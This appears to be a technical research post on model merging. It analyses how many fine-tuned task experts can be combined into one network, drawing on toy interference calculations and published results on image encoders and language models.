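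*Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also derived a limit of this kind, for packing many small networks into a large one. The limit depends on the total number of parameters in the small networks. The post's error calculation for networks with several layers was wrong. According to the follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, errors in the original design grew too much from layer to layer, and a revised design fixes this.

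*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework by setting the weights by hand. According to a comment on that post, the updated version works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of small networks, d is the width of each, and D is the width of the large network. With d = 25 and D = 768, only three small networks would fit. These networks have to compute accurately through several layers, which may be a stricter requirement than choosing the right label for an image. But even a limit that grows in proportion to the number of weights can be very low at the sizes people use.

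### The best scaling coefficient

So far we have added every update at full size. If we multiply them all by λ, task A loses a part 1 − λ of its own change, but the squared interference falls to λ²s. Measured relative to the squared size of A's own change, the total error is

E = (1 − λ)² + λ²s

The base model has λ = 0 and so an error of 1. To find the lowest error, we set the slope −2(1 − λ) + 2λs to zero, which gives

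best λ = 1/(1 + s), with remaining error E = s/(1 + s)

The table again uses n = 768 and r = 25. The last column is the number of tasks multiplied by 1 − E, the share of the base model's squared error that the merge removes for each task.

| Tasks | Interference s | Best λ | Remaining error | Total gain, in whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 12.4 |
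| 32 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 32.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 29.8 |

The error rises gradually as tasks are added, with no sudden change at 32. The number of tasks that fit therefore depends on how much error the user accepts. About four fit if the error must stay below 0.1, and eleven if it may reach 0.25. The total gain also keeps rising, but it can never exceed n/r, or about 31 whole tasks.

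If λ stays at 1, the error equals s, so beyond about 32 tasks the merged model is worse than the base model, and at 100 tasks its squared error is more than three times the base model's. A sudden collapse in an experiment may therefore result from a badly chosen λ as well as from a lack of room in the weights.

This toy model assumes random directions, updates of equal strength and a single layer. None of these holds exactly in a real network:

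- **Random directions.** Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, argue that updates from different tasks partly reuse the same feature directions. If the disturbances from the other 19 tasks had an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, s for 20 tasks would rise from 0.62 to 1.73, and the remaining error from 0.38 to 0.63. Sharing can also help in a scaled-down merge.
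- **Equal strengths.** A few strong updates can drown out many weak ones.
- **One layer.** In a deep network, each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have already disturbed. Later layers may amplify the error or dampen it.

Squared error also differs from accuracy. A classifier's answer changes only when the noise is large enough to give another label the highest score, so the classifier may tolerate a good deal of noise before its accuracy falls.

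One prediction does agree with experiment. Zhou and colleagues tried λ from 0.1 to 1 on eight image tasks and found that the best value rose when they reduced the interference, as the formula 1/(1 + s) implies.

### Giving each task a key

*Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make tasks overlap as if their directions were random. Each task gets a key. In the simplest version, this is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer. Before adding a task's weights to the sum, the method multiplies each column of the weight matrix by the matching entry of the key. To run the task, it multiplies each input by the same entry. The two sign changes cancel for that task's weights but scramble the other tasks' weights.

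Suppose that tasks A and B both have the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) for some output. A's key is (1, 1, −1, −1) and B's is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying each task's weights by its key, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the stored weights (2, 0, 0, −2). If the input for task A is (1, 1, 1, 1), multiplying it by A's key gives (1, 1, −1, −1), and the output is 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4, the same as A's weights alone would give. Without keys, the stored weights would be (2, 2, 2, 2) and the output would be 8.

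These two keys were chosen to cancel perfectly, but random keys leave some noise. Each key rotates a model's weights into a different part of the input space, nearly at right angles to the others. Cheung and colleagues show that with K models and M inputs to a layer, the squared noise is proportional to (K − 1)/M. If each model's weights use r directions equally and its inputs lie within those directions, the ratio of squared noise to the task's own squared signal is (K − 1)r/M, the same as the rank estimate. Keys can therefore reduce interference between heavily overlapping tasks to the level for random directions, but they do not remove that limit.

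In the main experiment, one network learned 50 tasks in sequence. Each task used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled into a different order. After all 50, accuracy on the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with keys and 61.8% without. With 2,048 units in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task was virtually unchanged after the other 49, but narrower networks forgot more, as the estimate suggests. A larger image network also learned five ten-class tasks with little loss of accuracy on the first.

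Cheung and colleagues tested up to 1,000 keys on slowly rotating pictures of clothes. The network did worse with 1,000 keys than with ten, though still better than with none. Each of the 1,000 models also had only a hundredth as much training data as each of the ten, so crowding may not explain the whole decline. The researchers did not determine the maximum number of models. Their networks also learned the tasks while sharing the same weights, rather than by adding together experts that had already been trained.

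Zhou and colleagues applied keys to finished task vectors. They flipped the signs of columns at random and also shuffled each task's updates among layers of the same type. The table compares this with the plain sum, with the share of gain retained in brackets:

| Tasks and encoder | Base model | Plain sum | Sum with keys | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, small CLIP encoder | 48.2% | 69.8% (51%) | 89.9% (99%) | 90.3% |
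| 20 tasks, larger CLIP encoder | 65.2% | 73.8% (30%) | 93.5% (98%) | 94.2% |

The keys take up almost no space because a computer can regenerate them from a short random seed. The system has to store the sum separately from the base model, which roughly doubles the memory, but the sum stays the same size however many tasks it holds. For the 20 tasks, the system needed about a ninth of the memory of separate experts.

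These results measure storage capacity, not single-model capacity. They also suggest that most of the accuracy loss in the plain sums comes from the directions of the task vectors, which disturb the other tasks much more than random directions would. The keys scramble the task vectors without changing their lengths, yet adding eight or even twenty scrambled vectors barely reduces accuracy.

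## Does merging fail because there are too many tasks, or because of which tasks they are?

Merges of many tasks have lower average accuracy than merges of a few, but they also contain different tasks, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the number of tasks or the choice of tasks caused it. The table shows accuracies from *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues, 2025) for the plain sum of task vectors on the usual sets of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, using the small CLIP encoder. The last column is the average gain over the base model multiplied by the number of tasks.

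| Tasks | Base model | Plain sum | Separate experts | Share of gain retained | Total gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.3% | 69.7% | 90.5% | 51% | 171 |
| 14 | 57.3% | 65.0% | 89.5% | 24% | 108 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 60.3% | 90.4% | 12% | 84 |

The share of gain retained falls by about three quarters between 8 and 20 tasks. The total gain also halves, so adding twelve experts reduced the gain on the first eight tasks by more than it added on the twelve new ones.

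The toy model in the previous section predicted a total gain that keeps rising as tasks are added, but it assumed that the disturbances from different tasks point in unrelated directions. If the disturbances have an average pairwise cosine of 0.1, interference grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks, and the total gain peaks at about 17 tasks and then falls. With more overlap, it would peak at fewer tasks. We would therefore expect the measured decline if real task vectors overlap substantially.

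### The same eight tasks in larger merges

The added tasks differ from the original eight. Judging by the averages in the table, the base model already scores about 69% on the six tasks that turn 8 into 14, and their experts score about 88%. Those experts improve on the base model by only about 19 points on average, compared with 42 for the original eight. The last six tasks are harder for the base model, which scores about 53% on them, and their experts average about 92%.

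A fairer comparison follows the original eight tasks as others join them. *AdaRank* (2025) includes accuracies for each task with the same encoder and the plain sum:

| Task | Base model | 8 merged | 14 merged | 20 merged | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 62.3% | 55.2% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 75.3% |
| Car models | 59.7% | 54.9% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| Aerial scenes | 60.7% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 64.6% | 96.1% |
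| Satellite images | 45.5% | 78.9% | 67.7% | 56.6% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 31.4% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 47.3% | 97.5% |
| Traffic signs | 32.6% | 69.7% | 47.0% | 41.4% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.5% | 97.3% | 80.8% | 70.5% | 99.7% |
| Textures | 43.8% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 46.2% | 79.4% |
| Average | 48.1% | 69.2% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 90.5% |

On these eight tasks, the share of gain retained falls from 50% to 30% and then to 19%. This drop is smaller than the one in the first table, so the change of tasks explains part of the decline there, but most of the decline remains when the tasks stay the same.

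The eight-task merge differs from the larger merges in more than the number of tasks. Its experts come from a different public release, and the scaling coefficient probably differed too. A smaller coefficient in the larger merges would move the weights less, which would explain why everyday scenes and car models score below the base model in the eight-task merge but recover in the larger ones.

*Scaling Laws in Model Merging* (Ecsedi, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, more carefully separates the number of tasks from the choice of tasks. It covers all 247 combinations of two or more experts from the original eight tasks, using LoRA adapters on the small and larger CLIP encoders. Each task appears in 35 of the 70 four-task merges and in 21 of the 28 six-task merges, so averaging over all merges of one size weights every task equally. Any trend in these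 averages with size therefore comes from the number of tasks.

Ecsedi found that as more tasks were merged, performance declined and the best scaling coefficient for the plain sum fell. The formula 1/(1 + s) from the previous section predicts the fall in the coefficient, since the interference s rises with every added task. A method that first expresses the adapters in a shared set of directions could keep a higher coefficient, and its advantage over the other methods grew as more tasks were merged.

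### Sixteen adapters

*Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared merges confined to a single rank-16 adapter with merges that could change the full weight matrices, as the number of LoRA adapters being merged increased from eight to sixteen. The table gives normalized accuracy, with the share of gain retained in brackets.

| Model | 8 adapters | 16 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5% | 71.8% |
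| Best merge into one rank-16 adapter | 70.7% (26%) | 73.1% (5%) |
| Best merge into full weights | 75.9% (39%) | 78.0% (22%) |

Normalized accuracy rises in both kinds of merge because the base model is already good at the added tasks, which include recognizing pets, food and household objects. But the share of the gain that the merged models retain falls steeply.

Limited rank explains only part of the single adapter's loss. The adapter has sixteen directions in each weight matrix, or one per task when it serves sixteen tasks. A full-weight merge of sixteen rank-16 adapters can use up to 256 directions, yet it still loses most of the experts' gain.

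How quickly accuracy falls with the number of tasks depends heavily on the merging method. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HR-Merge*, repeated the tests on 8, 14 and 20 tasks with experts for the small encoder. Their plain sums scored 70.0%, 65.1% and 61.2%, close to the figures of Skorobogat and colleagues. Their method starts from an existing merge, uses labelled validation examples to find the tasks that have lost most, and adds more of those tasks' missing changes. Its best results were 85.2%, 82.2% and 80.9%, or about 87%, 77% and 72% of the experts' gain.

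With that method, the total gain rises from 297 points for 8 tasks to 352 for 14 and 498 for 20. The network can therefore still gain from new tasks long after the plain sum has stopped improving. Better methods delay the decline, but they still lose some accuracy per task as more tasks are added. A later section describes merges of 200 models whose performance had fallen to the level of the base model.

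### When one task collapses

The number of tasks cannot explain why merges of equally many tasks differ so much. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, kept the number at eight and examined which tasks failed. They fine-tuned eight language models from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's T5 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of tests of English. For example, SST-2 tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, QQP tests whether it can tell if two questions mean the same thing, and WNLI depends on working out what a pronoun refers to.

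For each model, they merged the eight experts using five methods:

- plain averaging of the weights
- task arithmetic
- TIES, which trims small changes and settles sign conflicts
- DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest
- SLERP, which moves between models along an arc instead of a straight line

The loss on each task is the percentage by which the merged model's score fell below the expert's. Average losses ranged from 13% to 34%, except with DARE, where they reached 66%.

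The losses behind these averages varied widely by task. After plain averaging, the largest Qwen2.5 model lost about 2% on film reviews, 30% on duplicate questions and 85% on WNLI. With the other four methods, it lost between 77% and 87% on WNLI.

Some of these collapses may be less serious than they look. WNLI is a yes-or-no task, so a model that had lost the skill and was guessing would score about 50%. The merged model scored 12.7%, so it may have been giving systematically reversed answers, or answers in a form that the test did not accept. The test is also small. The expert's 84.5% and the merged model's 12.7% match 60 and 9 correct answers out of 71, the size of WNLI's public validation set.

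Something similar probably happened on the task of detecting duplicate questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 63.2% with all five methods. That is the share of pairs in the public validation set that are not duplicates, so the merged model was probably answering "not duplicate" every time. A wrong default answer may be much easier to repair than a lost skill.

### Is the task or the method responsible?

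Cao and colleagues ran a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within groups would predict. They grouped the losses once by task and once by method. On GLUE, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for task and 0.575 for method. They conclude that incompatible tasks cause collapse and that the choice of method matters little.

The evidence is strong for the first half of that conclusion but weak for the second. When the test groups losses by method, the enormous differences between tasks count as scatter and can easily hide a real difference between methods. A better test would compare the methods on the same task and model. On three of the eight models, DARE's average loss was about three times that of plain averaging, so the method clearly mattered there. The five methods also did not include the newer ones that score far above the plain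 sum on image tasks.

Cao and colleagues then drew 25 random groups of eight adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection for the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. They scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst task lost more than 30% of its expert's score. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its expert's score.

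One task in a group could fail after merging even when most of the others did not. In one group, the sixth task lost 78% of its score under plain averaging, while the next-worst task lost 16.5% and another gained 17%.

A worst-task score also depends on the number of tasks, even if each task's chance of collapsing doesn't change with the size of the merge. Suppose that each adapter had an independent 13% chance of losing more than 30%. About two thirds of groups of eight would then contain at least one such loss, as in the experiment, compared with about a quarter of pairs and 94% of groups of twenty. So larger merges of randomly chosen adapters will contain a collapse more often simply because they are more likely to include a fragile adapter.

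### Hidden states as a warning sign

A user who could identify the fragile task in advance could leave it out. Cao and colleagues compared two ways to identify such a task, using all 28 pairs of the eight GLUE experts for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

The first approach was to calculate four measures of conflict between two task vectors from the weights, including the share of weights with opposite signs and the cosine between the vectors. None had a statistically significant correlation with the loss after merging under any of the five methods.

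The second approach looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes inside its layers. The researchers ran every expert on the same forty examples, five from each task, and measured the distance between two experts' hidden states in the last layer. This distance did correlate with the loss (p-values from 0.001 to 0.006) for every method except DARE.

This result is consistent with the earlier example of a four-weight layer, where two updates changed different weights but still interfered because the tasks' inputs overlapped. Distances between hidden states reflect the inputs, which a comparison of weights leaves out. A later section examines a theorem that Cao and colleagues also derive from these distances.

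In merges of eight tasks, each task's difficulty score was the inverse of its average hidden-state similarity to the other seven. WNLI scored 4.9 and duplicate questions 2.5, while the other six GLUE tasks scored between 1.5 and 1.8. The score correlated with the loss in all four groups tested.

However, each of those correlations is based on only eight tasks, and a single extreme task can produce most of it. In one group of adapters, the task with by far the highest difficulty score, 8.2, lost 76% after plain averaging. But two tasks with scores of 1.6 and 1.9 lost 30% and 40%, while a task with a higher score of 2.8 lost only 9%. The measure seems more useful for identifying one extreme outlier than for ranking the other tasks.

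They also took the group whose sixth task had collapsed and made two new groups of eight, each replacing that task with an adapter that had a lower difficulty score. With TIES, the worst loss fell from 71% to 18% in one group and 19% in the other. The number of tasks stayed the same, so this is good evidence that one badly matched task can ruin the worst-case result of a merge.

It is weaker evidence for the difficulty score itself. The next-worst task in the original group had lost only about 16%, so replacing the collapsed task with almost any ordinary adapter would probably have helped. A comparison with randomly chosen replacements would show how much the score helps.

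### What the base model already knows

*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some experts retain their performance after merging better than others, regardless of which experts they are merged with. It defines an expert's mergeability as its average score on its own task after repeated merges with randomly chosen partners.

In one experiment, each task was a single factual question. The base model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, answered 1,107 of 1,931 multiple-choice questions correctly. For each of the other 824, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the Wikipedia article about the person or thing in the question. The adapter corrected the answer for 639 questions, and the researchers merged those 639 adapters in random groups.

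If all the adapters were equally robust, the number of successful merges per adapter would follow a binomial distribution, like counts of heads from identical biased coins. The actual counts were much more spread out, with some adapters surviving every merge and others surviving none.

Adapters survived more often when the base model had given the correct option almost as much probability as the option it rated most likely. This closeness was the best predictor of survival. The size of the weight change barely predicted it, with a rank correlation of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1.

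A threshold may explain this. Merging scales down each adapter's change and adds noise from the others. If the right answer was only slightly behind before the adapter's change, a small part of that change is enough to put it ahead, but if it was far behind, the model needs most of the change.

The second experiment used 81 adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs that each scored at least 99% on their own task. Accuracy after merging was again higher on tasks where the base model was more accurate. However, this comparison is biased. If the base model scores 80% on one task and 20% on another, a merge that erases everything both adapters learned will still score 80% and 20%. The experiment with single questions avoids this bias because the base model had answered all of them incorrectly.

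The image results in the table for individual tasks show the opposite pattern when measured by the share of gain retained. The eight-task sum retains 95% of the expert's gain on handwritten digits and 74% on house numbers, although the base model is weak on both. On everyday scenes and car models, two of the three tasks on which the base model is strongest, the sum is less accurate than the base model. The two digit tasks may help each other, and their experts may have changed the weights more. In either case, the base model's accuracy does not reliably predict which image experts' gains will survive merging.

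### Does the partner matter?

Rahamim and colleagues also took the single-question adapters that had survived every merge and combined them with partners of low, medium and high mergeability. The surviving adapters' accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the adapter, not of the group it joins.

This seems to conflict with the idea of incompatible tasks, but both sets of results may be right. WNLI's hidden states were far from those of nearly all the other GLUE experts, so its high difficulty score reflects WNLI itself at least as much as any particular pairing. The partner experiment also used only the most robust adapters, and the performance of fragile ones might still depend on which adapters they are merged with.

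On images, the choice of tasks to merge clearly matters. Huang and colleagues started from a strong eight-task merge and calculated the part of each expert's weight changes that the merge lacked. They kept the largest tenth of those missing changes, added them to the merge for one task at a time, and tested all eight tasks. This always improved the score on the task the changes came from, by 5.1 points on average. It lowered the score on the other tasks in all 56 combinations, by 11.7 points on average. For example, adding the changes for handwritten digits lowered the score on traffic signs by 27.9 points.

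Every pair of these tasks therefore conflicted at least somewhat in that merge, but some pairs conflicted much more than others. The harm is also larger than in an ordinary merge, because the researchers added the missing changes at full size to a model they had already tuned for all eight tasks.

### The effect of longer training

Even when the tasks are the same, the merged model's accuracy depends on how long each expert trained. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small CLIP encoder on the original eight tasks for different numbers of steps, then merged experts trained for the same number of steps. Before merging, the experts averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 steps and 90.0% after 2,048. But when merged by task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, the 256-step experts did about 3 points better. That difference is nearly as large as the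 one between task arithmetic and TIES at 2,048 steps.

The effect was stronger on seven language tasks with Google's T5-Base model. The experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same range, while the accuracy of their task-arithmetic merge fell by 3.7 points. Longer training did not hurt plain averaging, but plain averaging did worse than the other methods overall. LoRA adapters were more sensitive to long training than fully fine-tuned models.

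Horoi and colleagues traced the problem to a small number of difficult examples that dominate the later training steps. The experts memorise these examples, but the merged model mostly gets them wrong again. So after merging, the late weight changes do little for their own task but still interfere with the others.

How many tasks can be merged therefore depends on how long the experts are trained. Most image studies train them for about 2,000 steps, which works well for the individual experts but is too long for most merging methods. Some of the performance loss that these studies attribute to the number of tasks could disappear if training stopped earlier.

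### Joint training as a control

If a network of the same size can learn all the tasks together, its weights have room for them, and the loss comes from the way merging combines the experts. *AdaRank* gives scores for joint training on the original eight tasks, along with its own best merges:

| Model | Small encoder | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1% | 65.0% |
| Plain sum | 69.2% | 84.5% |
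| Joint training | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| Best merge in *AdaRank* | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| Separate experts | 90.5% | 94.1% |

On the small encoder, the plain sum scores 21.3 points below the separate experts, while joint training scores only 1.4 points below them, so the network's limited capacity can account for at most 1.4 points of the loss. Huang and colleagues cite a higher joint-training score for the larger encoder, 93.5%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

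Joint training also shows that one network can handle all eight tasks well, including those that suffer most in a sum. Traffic signs score 69.7% with the plain sum but 98.9% with joint training, slightly above the expert's 98.7%. The jointly trained model's largest loss on any task is 3.3 points, on car models.

This does not mean that the existing experts' weight changes could all be combined in one model without interfering. Joint training can learn features that serve several tasks at once, whereas separate training may have produced eight different solutions that together use more of the model's capacity. Joint training also needs the data for every task, which people who merge public models often don't have.

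*AdaRank*'s merges show that some combinations of the existing weight changes work. The method splits each task vector into its separate directions and uses unlabelled test images to decide which ones to keep. Its best merge matches joint training on eight tasks, although adjusting the merge to the test images gives it an advantage.

Eight tasks are not many, so the same control for twenty would be more informative. Even without it, the accuracy of a good merge sets a minimum for what the network can hold, because the merge is one fixed set of weights. When *AdaRank* merges twenty tasks on the small encoder with the same method, the original eight still average 87.0%, compared with 56.3% for the plain sum. The method of Huang and colleagues averages 80.9% over all twenty. The network was therefore far from full when the plain sum had lost nearly all of the experts' gain.

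These results don't show how many tasks the network could hold if it learned them through training, since neither eight nor twenty comes close to filling it. They also leave open why merging fails in language models. Cao and colleagues measure losses against separate experts, so the collapse in performance on WNLI and duplicate questions could come from the merging methods or from a real conflict between the tasks. Training a single Qwen2.5 model on all eight GLUE tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

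## Do larger models hold more merged tasks?

Larger models usually keep more of their experts' gains after merging. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from having more weights, because larger models also tend to be better at the tasks before fine-tuning and may need smaller changes to learn them. The clearest evidence comes from image encoders, because their results include the base model's accuracy.

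### Image encoders

*Task Alignment* (2026) reports the accuracy of plain sums on the usual sets of 8, 14 and 20 tasks for three CLIP encoders. ViT-L/14, the larger encoder in the earlier sections, has about 300 million weights. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million, nearly the same as the small encoder, ViT-B/32, but it cuts each image into smaller squares, so it does more computation. The last column multiplies the share of gain retained by the number of tasks, which gives the total gain as an equivalent number of fully retained tasks.

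| Encoder | Tasks | Base model | Plain sum | Separate experts | Share of gain retained | Total gain, in whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 55.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 53% | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 | 61.3% | 70.4% | 92.8% | 29% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20 | 59.7% | 68.2% | 93.2% | 25% | 5.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 64.7% | 84.9% | 95.8% | 65% | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 14 | 68.2% | 79.4% | 94.3% | 43% | 6.0 |
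| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 65.2% | 76.0% | 94.7% | 37% | 7.3 |

On ViT-L/14, the total gain keeps rising as tasks are added, even though the share retained falls. In the same tests, the small encoder retained 51%, 24% and 18% as tasks were added, so its total gain was no higher with 20 tasks than with 8.

The number of weights can't fully explain why ViT-L/14 retains more merged tasks, because ViT-B/16 also retains more than ViT-B/32 with almost the same number of weights. ViT-B/16 is the fairer comparison for ViT-L/14, which has about 3.5 times as many weights and keeps 1.2 to 1.5 times as many whole tasks. If capacity grew with the square root of the number of weights, ViT-L/14 would keep 1.9 times as many. But two encoders are too few to establish a growth rate, and these two also differ in depth and patch size.

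The figures for 20 tasks are also uncertain by several points. Wang and colleagues measured 65.7% for the 20-task sum on ViT-B/16, about 18% of the gain instead of 25%. Their search for the scaling coefficient may have been too coarse for so many tasks. Ramesh and colleagues measured 74.0% for their sum on ViT-L/14, about 30% of the gain.

The choice of merging method matters more than this difference in size. *Task Alignment* also includes a method, explained in a later section, that separates the tasks' directions before adding them. With 20 tasks, this method retained 59% of the gain on the small encoder, while the plain sum retained 37% on the larger one. Size still helped with this method, which retained 76% on ViT-L/14.

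### Language models with up to 64 billion weights

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, varied both model size and the number of experts. They used Google's PaLM-2 language model with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. At each size, they used a pretrained version and one that had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow written instructions on a wide range of tasks. They fully fine-tuned every version on eight kinds of task, such as summarization, sentiment analysis and answering questions about a text, and then merged two, four, six or eight experts using four methods.

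Yadav and colleagues scored each merged model on its experts' own tasks, which they call held-in tasks, as a fraction of the experts' performance. Larger models scored higher with few exceptions. The number of experts mattered much more for the pretrained models than for the instruction-tuned ones:

| Base model, 8 billion weights | 2 experts | 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
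| Instruction-tuned PaLM-2 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The models in both rows have the same number of weights, so size cannot explain the difference between 0.39 and 0.86. The decline along each row is less certain because the two-expert scores average three random pairs of tasks, while the eight-expert scores cover all the tasks. The comparison between rows is fair because both models used the same pairs.

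Like normalized accuracy, these fractions include what the base model could already do. A merged score of 0.86 would retain 30% of the experts' gain if the instruction-tuned model scored 0.80 before any fine-tuning on these tasks, but 77% if it scored 0.40. Instruction tuning probably raised that initial score considerably, even though it did not include the test tasks.

Yadav and colleagues also tested the merged models on held-out tasks, which none of the experts had trained on, such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each merged model usually beat its own base, and with instruction-tuned models the improvement grew as they added experts. When they merged more than six experts with at least 24 billion weights each, the result beat a model trained jointly on all eight kinds of task. The largest pretrained model gained about 30% over its base, which they attribute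 to the base's weak performance.

The held-out results show that merging can improve general ability, but they do not measure how many tasks the weights hold. Averaging several experts may cancel their individual quirks and keep what they share, such as a better grasp of instructions. That would help on a new task even if the merged model had lost much of each expert's specialty.

### A scaling law for merging

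*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of model size and the number of merged experts together. Wang, Gu and colleagues built 10,866 merged models from Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. At each size they trained nine experts: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. They then merged one to nine of these experts by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE.

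They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the correct next token. For each number of experts they averaged the loss over every possible choice of experts, or over a sample of choices for the larger models. One formula fitted the averages closely:

loss = L* + B/N^β + (A₀/N^γ)/(k + b)

N is the number of weights in billions, k is the number of experts, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms make up the floor, the loss that the formula approaches as k grows. The last term is the tail, which shrinks roughly as 1/k because the offset b is small.

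When all nine experts were averaged, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion, a drop of 42%. An appendix gives 0.453 for what seems to be the same merge at 32 billion weights, which would make the drop 39%. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge.

Most of that drop has little to do with merging, however. Their results for DARE include both sizes with one expert and with eight:

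| Weights | 1 expert | 8 experts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.521 | 0.463 | 0.057 |
| 72 billion | 0.464 | 0.425 | 0.039 |

Going from 0.5 to 32 billion weights lowers the loss by 0.296 with a single expert and by 0.318 with eight. So more than nine tenths of the benefit appears with just one expert, because larger language models predict text better even without merging.

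The fitted constants lead to the same conclusion. For biology, the formula gives a loss that falls from 1.59 with one expert to 1.46 with nine at 0.5 billion weights, and from 0.96 to 0.82 at 32 billion. Adding eight experts thus lowers the loss by about 0.14 at either size. The size of the tail was also nearly constant in algebra, analysis and chemistry. Code was the exception. The number of experts it needed to come within 0.01 of the floor fell from eight at 0.5 billion weights to five at 32 billion, while the number for biology stayed at about eighteen.

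### Where the 1/k comes from

The tail follows from averaging. The merge multiplies each expert's task vector by c/k, where c is a fixed number, usually 1. If μ is the mean task vector of all the experts that could have been chosen, the combined update for k random experts is cμ + ε, where ε is the error from sampling only k of them. As in any random sample, this error is zero on average, and its squared size shrinks as 1/k.

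Near the point θ₀ + cμ, the loss is approximately

L(θ₀ + cμ + ε) ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + a·ε + ½εᵀHε

Here a is the slope at that point and H is the curvature. Averaged over random choices of experts, the slope term disappears because ε is as likely to help as to hurt. The curvature term remains. If d is the difference between one expert's task vector and the mean, the result is

average loss ≈ L(θ₀ + cμ) + (c²/2k) × average of dᵀHd

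For example, suppose that half the experts raise a certain weight by 1 and the other half raise it by 3, and that c and the curvature are both 1. The mean change is 2. A single expert's change is off by 1, which adds ½ to the loss. The average change of two random experts is 2 half of the time and off by 1 otherwise, so it adds ¼ to the loss on average. With four experts, the average addition is ⅛.

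Wang, Gu and colleagues prove a theorem that adds a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/k. The theorem requires that the experts' vectors behave like independent draws from one population and that the curvature change smoothly. TIES and DARE alter the vectors before combining them, so for those methods the theorem applies to the altered vectors and does not give the effect of each alteration.

The floor is therefore the loss of the model made by adding c times the mean task vector to the base model. It is not the lowest loss the network could reach, nor the loss of the separate experts. A larger model has a lower floor if its base loss is lower or if adding the scaled mean vector reduces its loss more.

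The researchers drew experts from a pool of nine without repeating any, so a merge of all nine is exactly the pool's average and has no sampling error. The standard correction for such draws replaces 1/k in the error with 1/k − 1/9. This differs from 1/k only by a constant, so the formula still fits, but its floor describes a hypothetical unlimited supply of similar experts. With plain averaging, the differences between merges of equal size must also shrink to zero at nine, since there is only one way to choose all nine experts. The paper presents the shrinking differences as a sign of greater reliability, but drawing from a fixed pool would by itself produce some of the shrinkage.

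The law does not apply to a plain sum with a fixed coefficient λ. There the update grows as λkμ, and the same calculation gives

L(θ₀) + λk g·μ + ½λ²k²μᵀHμ + ½λ²k × average of dᵀHd

where g is the slope at the base model. The term with k² eventually dominates, and if the curvature along μ is positive, the loss rises. The version of task arithmetic in the study avoids this by multiplying the average of the vectors by 0.8. It is thus plain averaging moved a fifth of the way back to the base model, so it is unsurprising that the two methods gave similar losses.

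### Why the law doesn't count stored skills

The falling loss doesn't show that a model has stored nine skills. Averaging nine experts reduces each expert's own change to a ninth of its size and best preserves whatever the changes have in common. These experts probably have a lot in common, because all of them learned from worked solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1, and most belong to closely related fields.

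The loss is also averaged over the same nine domains however many experts are merged, so a single expert is tested on eight domains it was never trained for. Suppose each expert lowers the loss by 0.20 in its own domain and by 0.05 in each of the others. One expert then lowers the average by 0.067. If a merge of all nine lowers the loss by 0.08 in every domain, it improves the average more than one expert does, although each domain loses 60% of its own expert's gain.

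The measured effects of adding individual experts are consistent with this. In DARE merges of models with 32 billion weights, adding a biology expert lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076, and adding a physics expert lowered the loss on biology by 0.074. The averages for the three sciences imply that adding a science's own expert lowered the loss on that science by only about 0.1, so much of the benefit came from what the sciences share.

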